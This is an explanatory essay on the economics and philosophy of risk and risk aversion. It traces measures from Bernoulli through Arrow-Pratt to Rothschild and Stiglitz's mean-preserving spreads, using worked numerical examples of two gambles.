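# Can risk be defined without reference to preferences? Risk, risk aversion and the charge of circularity

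## The question and the terms it needs

In economics, risk aversion is a preference for certainty. A risk-averse person who is offered either €50 for sure or a coin toss that pays €100 or nothing takes the €50, although the coin toss also pays €50 on average. Economists use risk aversion to explain why people buy insurance and why investors require a higher return on shares than on government bonds. The idea dates from the eighteenth century and took its present mathematical form in the 1960s. Risk itself has been harder to define.

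The obvious definitions of risk and risk aversion are circular. A risk-averse person is someone who dislikes risk, and risk is whatever risk-averse people dislike about a gamble. The economists Mark Machina and Michael Rothschild wrote in 1987 that "risk is what risk-averters hate", and Aumann and Serrano (2007) adopted the line when they set out to measure riskiness in *An Economic Index of Riskiness*. Someone who knew neither what risk was nor which people were averse to it would learn nothing from the two definitions.

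Aumann and Serrano begin with a front-page New York Times story of March 21, 2004, about state pension funds that allegedly made unduly risky investments on the advice of consultants who stood to gain. A regulator who wanted to cap the riskiness of such funds would need a measure of riskiness that is the same for everyone. Aumann and Serrano compare the situation to talk about the weather, in which people disagree over whether it is too cold but can read the same thermometer. By the mid-1960s, the work of Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt had given economists a good theory of how averse different people are to risk, but it did not include a measure of riskiness that is the same for everyone. The question is whether such a measure can be built from a gamble's outcomes and their probabilities alone.

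### Possible harm and spread

Some of the difficulty comes from the word "risk". In ordinary speech, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), there is a risk when something undesirable may or may not happen. Lung cancer, for example, is a risk for smokers. Technical writers have given the word several more precise senses, all still about harm: the cause of the unwanted event (smoking is a health risk), its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. The last entered risk analysis with an American study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975 and is now the standard technical sense in many disciplines.

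According to *Risky Curves* (Friedman, Isaac and colleagues, 2014), a new definition took hold in economics in the second half of the twentieth century, which defines risk as the dispersion of possible outcomes, or how far they lie from one another. A free ticket that pays either €10 or €1,000 is very risky in this sense, though it carries no risk in the sense of harm. A bill for €100 that is certain to arrive does cause harm, but it has no dispersion because only one outcome is possible.

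The choice between the two meanings changes what a theory of risk aversion can claim. If risk means possible harm, people are averse to it by definition, because an outcome that nobody minded would not be a loss. If risk means spread, then, as Friedman and colleagues point out, people may dislike it, like it or not care, so we learn something about a person by finding that they are risk-averse. But somebody then has to show that spread is what risk-averse people mind.

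"Risk-averse" also has both an everyday and a technical meaning. Stefánsson and Bradley (2019), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, note that the everyday term describes people who shy away from actions that might well bring a loss or whose benefits are not guaranteed. In economics, it describes people who prefer a quantity of some good for sure to a gamble that yields the same quantity on average. Someone who is risk-averse in the economic sense need not avoid dangerous hobbies, and a mountaineer can be as risk-averse about money as anyone. The economist David Friedman complains in *Why Risk Aversion Isn't* that even people who think they understand the term assume otherwise.

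### Gambles and utilities

A gamble here is a list of possible changes in a person's wealth, each with a known probability. Hart (2011), in *Comparing Risks by Acceptance and Rejection*, measures outcomes this way, as gains and losses from what the person already has, so refusing a gamble means a change of zero. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, gives the example of European roulette, where a bet on number 5 wins with probability 1/37. Following the economist Frank Knight, theorists speak of "risk" when the probabilities are known, and of "uncertainty" when they are unclear, as in a bet on a football match.

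A gamble's distribution consists only of its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Two people with tickets in different lotteries that have the same prizes and odds face the same distribution, whatever they earn and however they feel about lotteries.

The average and the variance summarise a distribution crudely. The average, which economists also call the expected value, is the sum of the outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The variance is the average squared distance of the outcomes from that average. The ticket that pays €100 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise has an average of €50. Both outcomes lie 50 away from it, so the variance is 50 × 50 = 2,500. We can calculate both numbers without knowing anything about the person holding the ticket.

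To prefer one option to another is to regard it as more desirable or more worth choosing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers treat this as a judgement that explains a person's choices. Many economists instead identify preference with the choices themselves, or with the tendency to make them. On their view, defining risk through the preferences of risk-averse people means defining it through what those people would choose.

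A utility function turns a person's preferences into numbers, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The expected utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes:

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where the x's are the outcomes, the p's their probabilities and u the utility function. Expected utility theory holds that people prefer, or ought to prefer, the gamble for which this sum is larger. It is tempting to picture someone who first has utilities and then works out which gamble to take. The standard construction runs the other way. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy a handful of conditions (one is that whoever prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z), then some utility function exists whose expected value ranks gambles exactly as the person does. The theorist reads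 the utilities off the preferences. There is a live dispute, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lays out, over whether the resulting numbers measure something real, such as strength of desire, or merely summarise the preferences. On both views the numbers describe a person and not a gamble.

The coin-toss ticket shows how the reading-off works. Suppose someone finds the ticket exactly as good as €30 in cash. That sure sum is the ticket's certainty equivalent for this person. Set the utility of €0 at 0 and the utility of €100 at 10. These two values can be chosen freely, like the zero and the size of a degree on a temperature scale. The ticket's expected utility is half of 0 plus half of 10, which is 5. Since the person is indifferent between the ticket and €30, the utility of €30 must also be 5. The first €30 therefore adds five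 units of utility, as much as the remaining €70.

A utility function is concave if each further unit of money adds less utility than the one before, so that its graph rises ever less steeply. In expected utility theory, a risk averter is a person whose utility function for money is concave. One answer about one ticket does not establish that a person's whole utility function is concave, but a consistent pattern of such answers would.

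Someone who maximises expected utility and has a concave utility function prefers €50 for certain to the ticket. Compared with having €50, the ticket is an even chance of ending up €50 worse off or €50 better off, and on a concave function the loss lowers utility by more than the gain raises it. The same reasoning applies to any gamble, so the utility of the average is at least as great as the average of the utilities, or u(E[X]) ≥ E[u(X)]. Conversely, anyone who maximises expected utility and always likes the average for certain at least as well as the gamble has a concave utility function. A person whose certainty equivalent always equals the average is risk-neutral, and one who would give up more than €50 to keep the ticket is risk-seeking, at least for sums of that size.

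### Two gambles with the same average

Risk aversion in the sense of always preferring the average of a gamble for certain to the gamble itself is also called weak risk aversion. *Risk-insurance parity* (2025), a paper on insurance, still uses this definition and traces it to Arrow and Pratt. The condition refers only to sure sums, gambles and averages, not to risk. This removes half of the circularity, because we can identify who is risk-averse without first knowing what risk is.

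The definition gives much less help with risk, because it only separates sure sums from gambles. Riskiness seems to come in degrees, and a pension fund choosing between two investments learns little from being told that both are gambles. Two small gambles illustrate the problem. The amounts can be in any currency, or in thousands of it.

| | Possible loss | Possible gain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
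| Gamble A | 3, with probability 1/2 | 5, with probability 1/2 | 1 |
| Gamble B | 1, with probability 7/8 | 15, with probability 1/8 | 1 |

Gamble A's average is half of 5 minus half of 3, which is 1. Gamble B's is an eighth of 15 minus seven eighths of 1, which is also 1. Both gambles also meet the stricter definition of "gamble" used by Aumann and Serrano and by Hart, which requires a positive average, a reason to accept, and some chance of a loss, a reason to refuse.

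A weakly risk-averse person would rather have 1 for certain than take either gamble, but that preference doesn't show which gamble is riskier. Since the averages are equal, any difference in risk must lie elsewhere in the distributions. The loss in Gamble A is three times the loss in Gamble B, but Gamble B loses far more often, seven times in eight against one time in two. It is less clear how Gamble B's large prize affects its risk. The prize spreads the outcomes further apart, which matters if risk means spread, yet winning 15 harms nobody. Specialists disagree about such cases, and the answer here depends on which account of risk is used.

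### What an objective notion of risk would have to be

Hart wants to compare gambles by their "inherent" riskiness, independently of the decision-maker and using only outcomes and probabilities. Aumann and Serrano likewise call riskiness objective, the same for all individuals, and contrast it with desirability, which varies from person to person. "Objective" here can refer to at least three requirements.

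A notion of risk is distribution-based if it depends only on the outcomes and their probabilities. Variance is an example, since the coin-toss ticket has a variance of 2,500 no matter who holds it.

A quantity is agent-independent if it is the same for every person, whatever their tastes or wealth. Every distribution-based quantity is agent-independent, but some agent-independent quantities depend on more than a distribution. For instance, how closely a share price follows the rest of the stock market is the same for every investor, but it can't be worked out from the share's own outcomes and probabilities. A certainty equivalent is neither agent-independent nor distribution-based, because one person may value the ticket at €30 and another at €45.

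The strongest demand is that a notion of risk be preference-free, meaning that one can define and justify it without mentioning anyone's preferences. Aumann and Serrano's index meets the other two demands but not this one. They calculate it from the distribution alone, and it is the same for everybody, but they justify it by a principle about people, roughly that those who are less risk-averse accept riskier gambles. Nothing is wrong with this mathematically. But the suspicion of circularity concerns the dependence on preferences, and the fact that the index is the same for everybody does not answer it.

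Without the words "and justify", this demand would be trivial to satisfy. The number of entries on a gamble's list of outcomes depends only on the distribution, not on anyone's tastes, but nobody would call it riskiness. Variance is a better candidate, and its formula does not refer to preferences either. Still, someone who proposes variance as a measure of risk has to justify the name, and if the reason is that people dislike variance, the justification depends on preferences. Defining risk as possible harm brings preferences into the definition itself, because harm is an undesirable event, meaning one that somebody does not want. This may be part of why economists were drawn to defining risk as spread.

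Foster and Hart's *An Operational Measure of Riskiness* (2009) offers a more serious candidate for a preference-free notion of risk. They assign each gamble a critical level of wealth, below which accepting the gamble becomes risky. They justify this number by showing that people who ignore it may see their wealth dwindle or may go bankrupt, without appealing to what risk-averse people dislike. A sceptic can still ask whether treating dwindling wealth as bad already assumes a preference, if only the very common one for more money over less.

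## Bernoulli, Pratt and Arrow: how risk aversion came to be measured, 1738–1965

Economists learned to measure risk aversion without first settling what risk is. Their method goes back to a paper that the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli published in Latin in 1738, which Louise Sommer translated as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). In it, Bernoulli measures how much a risky proposition is worth to a particular person. He does not define risk, despite the title, and Sommer explains in a note that by "risks" he means risky propositions.

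Mathematicians before Bernoulli valued a gamble at its average payoff. They saw no reason why one of two people facing identical risks should expect more than the other, so a gamble's value depended only on its distribution of payoffs and was the same for everyone. Bernoulli objected with the case of a very poor man who somehow obtains a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. He thought the poor man would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. If the ticket were worth its average, 10,000 ducats, to everyone, the poor man would be wrong to sell at 9,000.

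Bernoulli's remedy was to average utility instead of money. He supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has, so a ducat adds half as much utility for someone twice as rich. Adding up these small gains produces a logarithmic utility function, which is concave. He then valued a gamble at what economists now call its certainty equivalent.

He applied this to a player who owns 100 ducats and stakes 50 of them on a fair game with even chances, ending with either 50 or 150. On the logarithmic scale, the loss lowers utility by 0.69 and the gain raises it by only 0.41. The player's position is therefore worth √(50 × 150), or about 87 ducats, so playing costs about 13. Bernoulli called this "Nature's admonition to avoid the dice altogether". For someone who owns 200 ducats, the same stake costs little more than 6. Nothing in the argument refers to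 spread or danger.

The same reasoning explains insurance. A Petersburg merchant expects a cargo worth 10,000 rubles from Amsterdam, on a route where five ships in a hundred sink. The average loss is 500 rubles, but insurance costs 800. Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should buy it if his other wealth is below 5,043 rubles, and that anyone with more than 14,243 rubles does well to sell it. He applied the same rule to the puzzle that had started him thinking, a coin-tossing game later known as the St Petersburg game. The prize doubles with every toss until heads comes up, so the average prize is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay much to play. On Bernoulli's rule, the game is worth about three ducats to a player who owns ten and about six to one who owns a thousand.

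Daniel Bernoulli's cousin Nicolas, who had posed the puzzle, accepted the theory for a man valuing his own prospects. He thought the case was different for a third person who, somewhat like a judge, has to value the players' prospects fairly. This is close to the position of Aumann and Serrano's regulator, who needs a figure that is the same for every investor. Daniel's figure depends on the person's wealth. By his rule, a person with wealth of 10 values Gamble A at 0.25 and Gamble B at 0.23, and so slightly prefers A. A person with wealth of 4 values A at −1 and B at −0.22, because losing 3 would leave that person with only 1. The two people rank the same gambles in opposite orders even though they have the same utility function.

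### Utility from choices among gambles

Economists made little use of this theory for two centuries. Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage suggested a reason in 1948, in a passage quoted by Starmer (2004) in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*. If each further unit of money adds less utility, a person who maximises expected utility never takes a fair bet, but people do gamble. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall therefore kept diminishing marginal utility but gave up utility maximisation as an account of risky choice.

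Bernoulli also assumed, without giving a reason, that a person should go by average utility rather than, say, the worst case. Von Neumann and Morgenstern supplied a reason by deriving the averaging from conditions on preferences. Starmer gives the usual modern version, which has three conditions. First, a person can rank all gambles consistently. Second, if one gamble is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between. Third, if a person prefers X to Y, they still prefer X after each is mixed in the same proportion with any third gamble Z. The derivation depends most on this last condition, called independence. Schilirò (2017), in *Economics versus psychology*, notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list it as a separate axiom.

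The economist Paul Samuelson defended independence with the example of a coin toss. Suppose tails gives you Z whatever you choose, and heads gives you either X or Y, depending on your choice. Your choice makes no difference if tails comes up, so you can ignore tails and choose as if heads were certain. The preferences of anyone who accepts this and the other two conditions already follow expected utility.

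This required a change in what utility means, since the numbers now come from choices among gambles and not, as in Bernoulli, from the satisfaction that money brings. Friedman and Savage insisted that choices without risk could not supply these numbers. Marshall, they wrote, had not needed "any quantitative concept of utility" for riskless choices. Three people with the utility functions w, √w and w², where w is wealth, will all choose the larger of two sure sums, so the curvature of their functions affects only their choices involving risk. If they had no other money, they would exchange a ticket paying €100 or nothing on a coin toss for €50, €25 and about €71 respectively. Savage repeated the warning in 1954, according to Quiggin's *Expected utility* (2002), telling readers not to confuse the new function with the "almost obsolete" utility of riskless situations.

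The French economist Maurice Allais disagreed, and thought it natural to read a concave function as diminishing satisfaction from money. Cohen (1995) reports in *Risk-Aversion Concepts in Expected- and Non-Expected-Utility Models* that Allais and others complained that expected utility theory fuses this trait with a person's attitude to risk, although the two are psychologically independent. The complaint has some merit. Bernoulli used the curve to explain why someone would refuse the bet. If the curve only describes refusals, it is less clear what it explains, and critics have pressed this point since 2000.

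Friedman and Savage were more interested in prediction, and wanted a utility function that fits people who buy both insurance and lottery tickets. They proposed one that is concave at low wealth, convex in the middle and concave again at high wealth. A person whose wealth is near the point where the curve turns convex will pay to avoid a large loss and also pay for a small chance of rising into the upper region. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz pointed out some awkward consequences, which the HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* lists. People just below the upper region would not insure against a huge, improbable loss, and the very rich would never take a fair bet, although rich people do gamble at Monte Carlo. Markowitz proposed measuring utility from a person's customary wealth instead.

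In a second paper, in 1952, Friedman and Savage defended expected utility itself by arguing that its axioms are plausible and that people who would not deliberately violate a principle probably do not violate it much. Starmer replies that people can endorse a principle without following it, and that nobody had shown how to infer their behaviour from their endorsement.

### Pratt's measure

A concave utility function shows that a person is averse to risk, but not how averse. The second derivative u″, which describes how the graph bends, can't measure this alone because the unit of utility is arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by ten makes u″ ten times larger but leaves every choice unchanged.

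The statistician John Pratt found a better measure in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (1964), by starting from an amount of money. The risk premium of a gamble is its average minus its certainty equivalent, which is the most a person would give up, on average, to be rid of the uncertainty. Take a person with wealth w and a fair gamble z, meaning one whose average is zero, with variance σ². The premium π is the sure loss that is exactly as bad as the gamble:

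u(w − π) = E[u(w + z)].

Suppose the gamble is small. Then π is small too, and the left side is close to u(w) minus π times the slope of the function:

u(w − π) ≈ u(w) − πu′(w).

On the right side, Pratt kept one more term, the one that reflects the bend:

u(w + z) ≈ u(w) + zu′(w) + ½z²u″(w).

Now take the average. The middle term vanishes because z averages zero, and z² averages σ², so the right side becomes u(w) + ½σ²u″(w). Setting the two sides equal and solving for π gives

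π ≈ ½σ² × (−u″(w)/u′(w)).

The fraction at the end is the person's absolute risk aversion at wealth w. Changing the unit of utility multiplies its top and bottom by the same number, so the objection to u″ doesn't apply to it. We can test the formula on Bernoulli's dice player, whose logarithmic utility makes absolute risk aversion 1/w. The stake of 50 ducats has a variance of 2,500, so the formula gives a premium of 12.5 ducats if the player has 100 ducats and 6.25 if the player has 200. The exact premiums are 13.4 and 6.35.

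The formula also splits the premium into the variance, which depends only on the gamble, and the fraction, which depends on the person. If the formula held for all gambles, variance would be the objective measure of risk.

### Gambles A and B

It does not hold for all gambles, as Gambles A and B show. Take a person with constant absolute risk aversion of 0.1, whose utility is −exp(−0.1w). Neither gamble is fair, but each is a sure gain of 1 plus a fair gamble, so the formula still applies. The variance of A is 16, since both outcomes lie 4 away from the average. The variance of B is ⅞ × 2² + ⅛ × 14², which is 28.

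To find the exact premium, we need the certainty equivalent. For A, the average of exp(−0.1x) over the outcomes x is ½e^0.3 + ½e^−0.5, or 0.9782. The certainty equivalent is −10 times the natural logarithm of this average, or 0.22. The same steps give a certainty equivalent of 0.05 for B.

| | Variance | Premium by the formula | Exact premium | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 16 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
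| Gamble B | 28 | 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The approximation is very good for A, but for B it is nearly 50% larger than the true premium and predicts the wrong decision. A premium of 1.4 exceeds B's average gain of 1, which implies that this person would refuse B, when they would actually accept it by a small margin.

B's large prize causes the error. Pratt's derivation replaces the utility curve around the average with a parabola. If we choose the unit of utility so that the curve has slope 1 at the average, the parabola assigns d − 0.05d² to an outcome d above it. This expression rises until d is 10 and then falls. B's prize lies 14 above the average, so the parabola gives it a utility of only 4.2, the same as for an outcome 6 above. Its true utility is 7.5. Both of A's outcomes are close enough to the average for the parabola to fit.

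So B's variance overstates how much this person minds B. The textbook chapter *Risk Aversion* correctly notes that the formula works "at least when the variance is small". If we divide all of B's amounts by ten, the formula overshoots by about 4 per cent instead of 47.

Absolute risk aversion is measured per unit of money, so the meaning of a value of 0.1 depends on the unit. If the unit is one euro, this person is absurdly timid and would turn down a coin toss that costs €7 on tails, however much it pays on heads. If the unit is a thousand euros, the attitude is much more familiar.

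### From small gambles to all gambles

Pratt's number would be of limited use if it governed only tiny gambles. The "in the large" of his title refers to a theorem that removes the limit when we compare people. Take two people, Ida and Tom. According to the theorem, these three statements are equivalent:

- Ida's absolute risk aversion is at least as great as Tom's at every level of wealth.
- Ida's utility function is a concave function of Tom's.
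- Ida's risk premium is at least as great as Tom's for every gamble, large or small, at every level of wealth.

The proof begins by writing Ida's utility function as an increasing function T of Tom's, which is always possible because both rise with money. Differentiating twice shows that her absolute risk aversion equals his minus (T″/T′) times the slope of his utility function. Since that slope and T′ are positive, her risk aversion is at least as great as his everywhere exactly when T″ is never positive, that is, when T is concave.

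For any gamble, Ida's expected utility is the average of T applied to Tom's utilities. Since T is concave, this average is no greater than T applied to Tom's expected utility, which is Ida's utility from Tom's certainty equivalent. She therefore likes his certainty equivalent at least as well as the gamble, so her own can't be higher and her premium can't be smaller. This statement about premiums in turn implies that Ida's number is never lower than Tom's. If it were lower at some level of wealth, then by the formula for small gambles she would pay less than he would to avoid a small enough gamble there, which is a contradiction.

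Crawford (1991), in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, adds an equivalent statement about investment. If Ida and Tom each divide the same sum between a safe asset and a risky one with a higher average return, Ida never puts more into the risky one than Tom does. He also points out that the theorem ranks only some pairs of people. A person with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility has an absolute risk aversion above 0.1 when wealth is below 10 and below 0.1 when wealth is above 10, so the theorem doesn't rank that person against the one in the table.

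### Arrow's two measures

Kenneth Arrow reached the same measure independently in a 1963 Helsinki lecture, published in 1965. According to Mark Rubinstein, quoted in Kadane and Bellone (2009), the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had formulated it as early as 1952. As the economist Menahem Yaari recounts in *Kenneth J. Arrow's Work on Coping with Risk and Uncertainty*, Arrow disliked Friedman and Savage's wavy curve. He suspected that people gamble because they exaggerate very small probabilities, not because of how they value wealth, but he left the difficulty unresolved.

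Arrow paired absolute risk aversion with relative risk aversion, which is absolute risk aversion multiplied by wealth. The absolute measure suits gambles in fixed amounts, such as losing 3 or gaining 5, while the relative measure suits gambles in proportions of wealth, such as losing 3 per cent or gaining 5 per cent. Each measure is constant for a family of utility functions.

With constant absolute risk aversion α, utility is −exp(−αw). An extra k of wealth multiplies all utilities by the same positive number, exp(−αk), so it changes no choice. The person in the table would pay 0.78 to be rid of A's uncertainty, whatever their wealth. With constant relative risk aversion, utility is a power of wealth or its logarithm, and the premium doubles when wealth and stakes both double. Bernoulli's logarithm has a relative risk aversion of 1 at every level of wealth. The mathematician Gabriel Cramer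 had proposed the square root, which has a relative risk aversion of ½, in a letter of 1728, ten years before Bernoulli's paper appeared.

Arrow thought neither family was quite right. He expected absolute risk aversion to fall with wealth, since richer people are usually more willing to take a given gamble, and relative risk aversion to rise. The first expectation is widely accepted, and it counts against quadratic utility functions, which imply that people put less money into risky assets as they get richer. Yaari notes that Arrow's hypotheses also undermine judging investments by average and variance alone, which quadratic utility had helped to justify.

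### Comparing people by the gambles they accept

Yaari's *Some remarks on measures of risk aversion and on their uses* (1969) gives a way to compare people's risk aversion without using derivatives. It describes a gamble by what it pays in each possible state of the world. Every gamble on one coin toss is then a point on a plane, with the payoff for heads on one axis and the payoff for tails on the other. The gambles a person accepts form a region called the acceptance set. Ida is more risk-averse than Tom if he accepts every gamble she accepts, so that her acceptance set lies inside his.

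If this holds at every level of wealth, it agrees with Pratt's ranking. Suppose Ida had the higher certainty equivalent for some distribution of final wealth, and both of them started with a sum between her certainty equivalent and his. She would exchange the sum for the distribution and he would not, so her region would not lie inside his. The same idea applies to one person at different levels of wealth. Li (2013), in *On Aumann and Serrano's Economic Index of Risk*, proves Yaari's result that absolute risk aversion never rises with wealth if and only if a person who accepts a gamble at one level of wealth accepts it at every higher level. Someone with Bernoulli's utility function fits this pattern, refusing A with wealth of 4 and accepting it with wealth of 10.

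Yaari's comparison uses only which gambles people accept or refuse, without ranking the gambles by risk. Weak risk aversion avoids the circularity for the same reason, since its definition uses only averages and sure sums. Cohen calls such definitions intrinsic because they don't depend on expected utility or any other theory of choice. Calling this "risk aversion" still assumes that a sure sum has no risk and a gamble has some, but that assumes very little about risk.

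It is also too weak to distinguish A from B. The person in the table pays a larger premium to be rid of B, but the person with Bernoulli's utility and wealth of 4 has a premium of 2 for A and only 1.22 for B. Both are risk averse, yet their premiums rank A and B in opposite orders, so a larger premium for B doesn't show that B is riskier.

Ross (1981), in *Some Stronger Measures of Risk Aversion in the Small and the Large*, found the Arrow–Pratt measures generally too weak for comparing one risky situation with another. Pratt's theorem concerns people who can exchange a gamble for a sure sum. If two people's wealth is already uncertain and they can pay to remove only part of the uncertainty, the more risk-averse person may pay less. Cohen distinguishes aversion to risk from aversion to an increase in risk, and economists in 1965 could define only the first. To define the second, they had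 to say what makes one gamble riskier than another, which Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz set out to do in 1970.

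## Rothschild and Stiglitz: what makes one gamble riskier than another, 1969–1974

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, began with four rules that people already found natural. Take two gambles, X and Y. We might call Y the riskier one for any of these reasons:

- Y is X plus noise, so that its holder gets whatever X pays and then faces a further fair gamble.
- Every risk averter prefers X to Y, although the two have the same average.
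- Y has more probability in its tails and less in the centre, with the same average.
- Y has the greater variance.

Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that the rules about noise, risk averters and tails always give the same ranking of gambles, and that variance sometimes gives a different one. Only the rule about risk averters mentions preferences, so the other two define the same ranking without them, which bears on the charge of circularity.

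Two lottery tickets illustrate the noise rule. Ticket X has four equally likely prizes of 0, 10, 10 and 20. Replacing each prize of 10 with a coin toss between 5 and 15 gives ticket Y, which has equally likely prizes of 0, 5, 15 and 20. The rule applies whenever Y has the same distribution as X plus noise, even if Y was not produced this way.

The noise Z must average zero whatever X has paid (E[Z | X] = 0). Early drafts of the paper asked only that the noise be uncorrelated with X, and the economist Arthur Goldberger pointed out that the two conditions differ. Suppose X pays 0, 10 or 20 with equal probability, and the "noise" adds 1 to the 0 and to the 20 but subtracts 2 from the 10. This noise averages zero, is uncorrelated with X and raises the variance. But the new prizes are 1, 8 and 21, so someone who worries mainly about the worst outcome would welcome the change.

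### Moving probability outwards

The rule about tails is harder to make exact. A mean-preserving spread moves some probability from a point in the middle to a lower point and a higher point, in proportions that leave the average unchanged. Moving the probability of 1/2 at 10 so that 1/4 goes to 5 and 1/4 to 15 turns 0, 10, 10, 20 into 0, 5, 15, 20. If the lower point were 9 instead of 5, five sixths of the probability moved would have to go there and one sixth to 15.

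Riskiness should also be transitive: if Y is riskier than X, and W is riskier than Y, then W is riskier than X. Rothschild and Stiglitz therefore allowed any number of spreads in a row. The result of several spreads need not look like a single spread. For example, if an even chance of 10 or 30 is changed by spreading the 10 to 5 and 15 and the 30 to 25 and 35, the result is an equal chance of 5, 15, 25 or 35. The average is still 20, but half of the probability is now closer to 20 than any of it was before.

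We therefore can't tell by looking at the tails whether a series of spreads leads from one gamble to another. The test that Rothschild and Stiglitz found uses distribution functions. The distribution function F(x) of X is the probability that X pays x or less, and G(x) is the same for Y. Add up the difference between them from the lowest outcome to some amount y:

T(y) = ∫ [G(x) − F(x)] dx, taken from the lowest outcome up to y.

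The two integral conditions are that T(y) is never negative and that T is zero at the highest outcome. The area under F up to y equals the average amount by which X falls short of y, counting any payment above y as a shortfall of zero. So T(y) is Y's average shortfall from y minus X's. The first condition therefore requires Y's average shortfall to be at least as large as X's for every y, and the second requires the two gambles to have the same average.

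For the two tickets, the shortfalls are:

| Target y | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall of 0, 10, 10, 20 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 10 |
| Average shortfall of 0, 5, 15, 20 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 | 10 |
| T(y) | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |

T changes in a straight line between neighbouring outcomes, so we only need to check it at the outcomes. T is never negative here and ends at zero, so 0, 5, 15, 20 is the riskier ticket.

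### Why the three rules agree

Rothschild and Stiglitz proved three implications that form a loop, so that each condition implies the other two.

Noise implies that every risk averter prefers X. Suppose Y has the distribution of X + Z, and X has just paid x. The holder of Y now faces a fair gamble around x, and a risk averter likes x for certain at least as well:

E[u(x + Z) | X = x] ≤ u(x).

This is true for every x. Averaging over the possible values of x gives E[u(Y)] ≤ E[u(X)].

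If all risk averters like X at least as well as Y, the integral conditions hold. Rothschild and Stiglitz count straight-line utility functions as concave, even u(x) = −x, which belongs to someone who wants to be poorer. If that person and a person with u(x) = x both like X at least as well as Y, the two averages must be equal, so T ends at zero. For any target y, someone who minds only falling short of it has the utility function u(x) = −max(y − x, 0), which is concave because it rises steadily up to y and is flat after that. Since this person also likes X at least as well as Y, X's average shortfall from y can't exceed Y's, so T(y) is not negative.

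Proving that the integral conditions imply noise is the hard part, because the noise has to be constructed. The first of three steps is to find a series of spreads that turns X into Y. Abe (2024), in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, gives a simple method. He takes the lowest outcome that has too little probability, the lowest one above it that has too much, and the lowest one above that which has too little. He then moves probability from the middle outcome to the other two, keeping the average fixed, until one of the three has the right amount. Abe proves that the integral conditions still hold after each move, so the procedure can continue, and that it finishes after a finite number of moves.

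One of his examples, with the amounts multiplied by ten, starts with a gamble that pays 3, 5 or 8 with probability 1/10 each and 10 otherwise. The riskier gamble pays 1, 6 or 9 with probability 1/10 each and 10 otherwise. Few people could see by inspection that spreads lead from one to the other, since two of the three amounts have gone up. The method takes four moves:

1. All the probability at 3 goes to 1 and 6.
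2. Three quarters of the probability at 5 goes to 1 and 6, which gives 6 the right amount.
3. The rest of the probability at 5 goes to 1 and 9.
4. All the probability at 8 goes to 1 and 9.

The second step is to express each spread as added noise. When a gamble pays the middle amount, its holder sometimes has to exchange that amount for a fair gamble between the lower and higher amounts.

The third step combines the pieces of noise into one. Write the probabilities of the outcomes of X as a row f, and the outcomes as a column a. A table C describes the noise from one spread, with each row showing how the noise redistributes one outcome's probability. Each row sums to 1 and has the original outcome as its average, so Ca = a, and the new probabilities are fC. If a second table D describes the next spread, the combined table is CD, and CDa = Ca = a, so the combined noise averages zero around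 every outcome of X. A limiting argument extends the result from gambles with finitely many outcomes to all gambles whose outcomes lie within fixed bounds.

Anyone can check the integral conditions from two lists of outcomes and probabilities, without knowing people's preferences, but the conditions hold in exactly those cases where all risk averters agree. Conversely, a person's utility function is concave if and only if they never prefer the riskier of two gambles that the spread order ranks. This gives expected utility theory a definition of aversion to an increase in risk, called strong risk aversion, alongside weak risk aversion. A gamble is always a spread of its own average, as *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) notes, so anyone who dislikes all spreads is also weakly risk-averse. For people who maximise expected utility, the reverse is also true, because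 weak risk aversion implies a concave utility function.

The same distinction applies when comparing how risk-averse two people are. According to *Risk Aversion and Insurance Propensity* (2023), Yaari's comparison corresponds to weak risk aversion and Ross's to strong risk aversion.

Rothschild and Stiglitz admitted that nobody can prove one definition better than another, but added that this "is not a license for agnosticism". A remark Rothschild made with Machina in 1987 again raises the separate question of whether the theorem removes the circularity.

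### A mistake in the proof, and older mathematics

The 1970 paper defined a spread slightly differently, as taking probability from two separate points in the middle and moving one portion down and the other up. Rasmusen and Petrakis (1992), in *Defining the Mean-Preserving Spread*, found a false step in the proof that a series of such spreads always exists, a "less than" that should be "less than or equal to". The step assumes that the two middle points differ. In the pair of tickets above, both are 10, so all the probability that has to move sits at a single point, and no finite series of the original spreads leads from 0, 10, 10, 20 to 0, 5, 15, 20.

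The remedy is to define a spread with one middle point, as above. Rasmusen (2019), in *The Story of "Defining the Mean-Preserving Spread"*, recounts that Rothschild conceded "a glitch in our proof" in reply to the discovery, and that the journal rejected the correction because it did not print corrections. The same journal printed a comment by Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997), who reported an error in the same lemma and said that all the paper's conclusions survived. Rasmusen and Petrakis had thought that the two kinds of spread were interchangeable. Abe reports that Rajat Deb and Tae Kun Seo showed in 2011 that the two are not interchangeable and that the lemma holds only with the simpler kind.

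Mathematicians knew much of the theorem before 1970, as Rothschild and Stiglitz acknowledged in 1972. Abe traces the link between noise and the redistribution of probability to a 1965 theorem by Volker Strassen. Mathematicians now call the spread order the convex order, and *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One* (2026) still cites Rothschild and Stiglitz for interpreting it as increasing risk.

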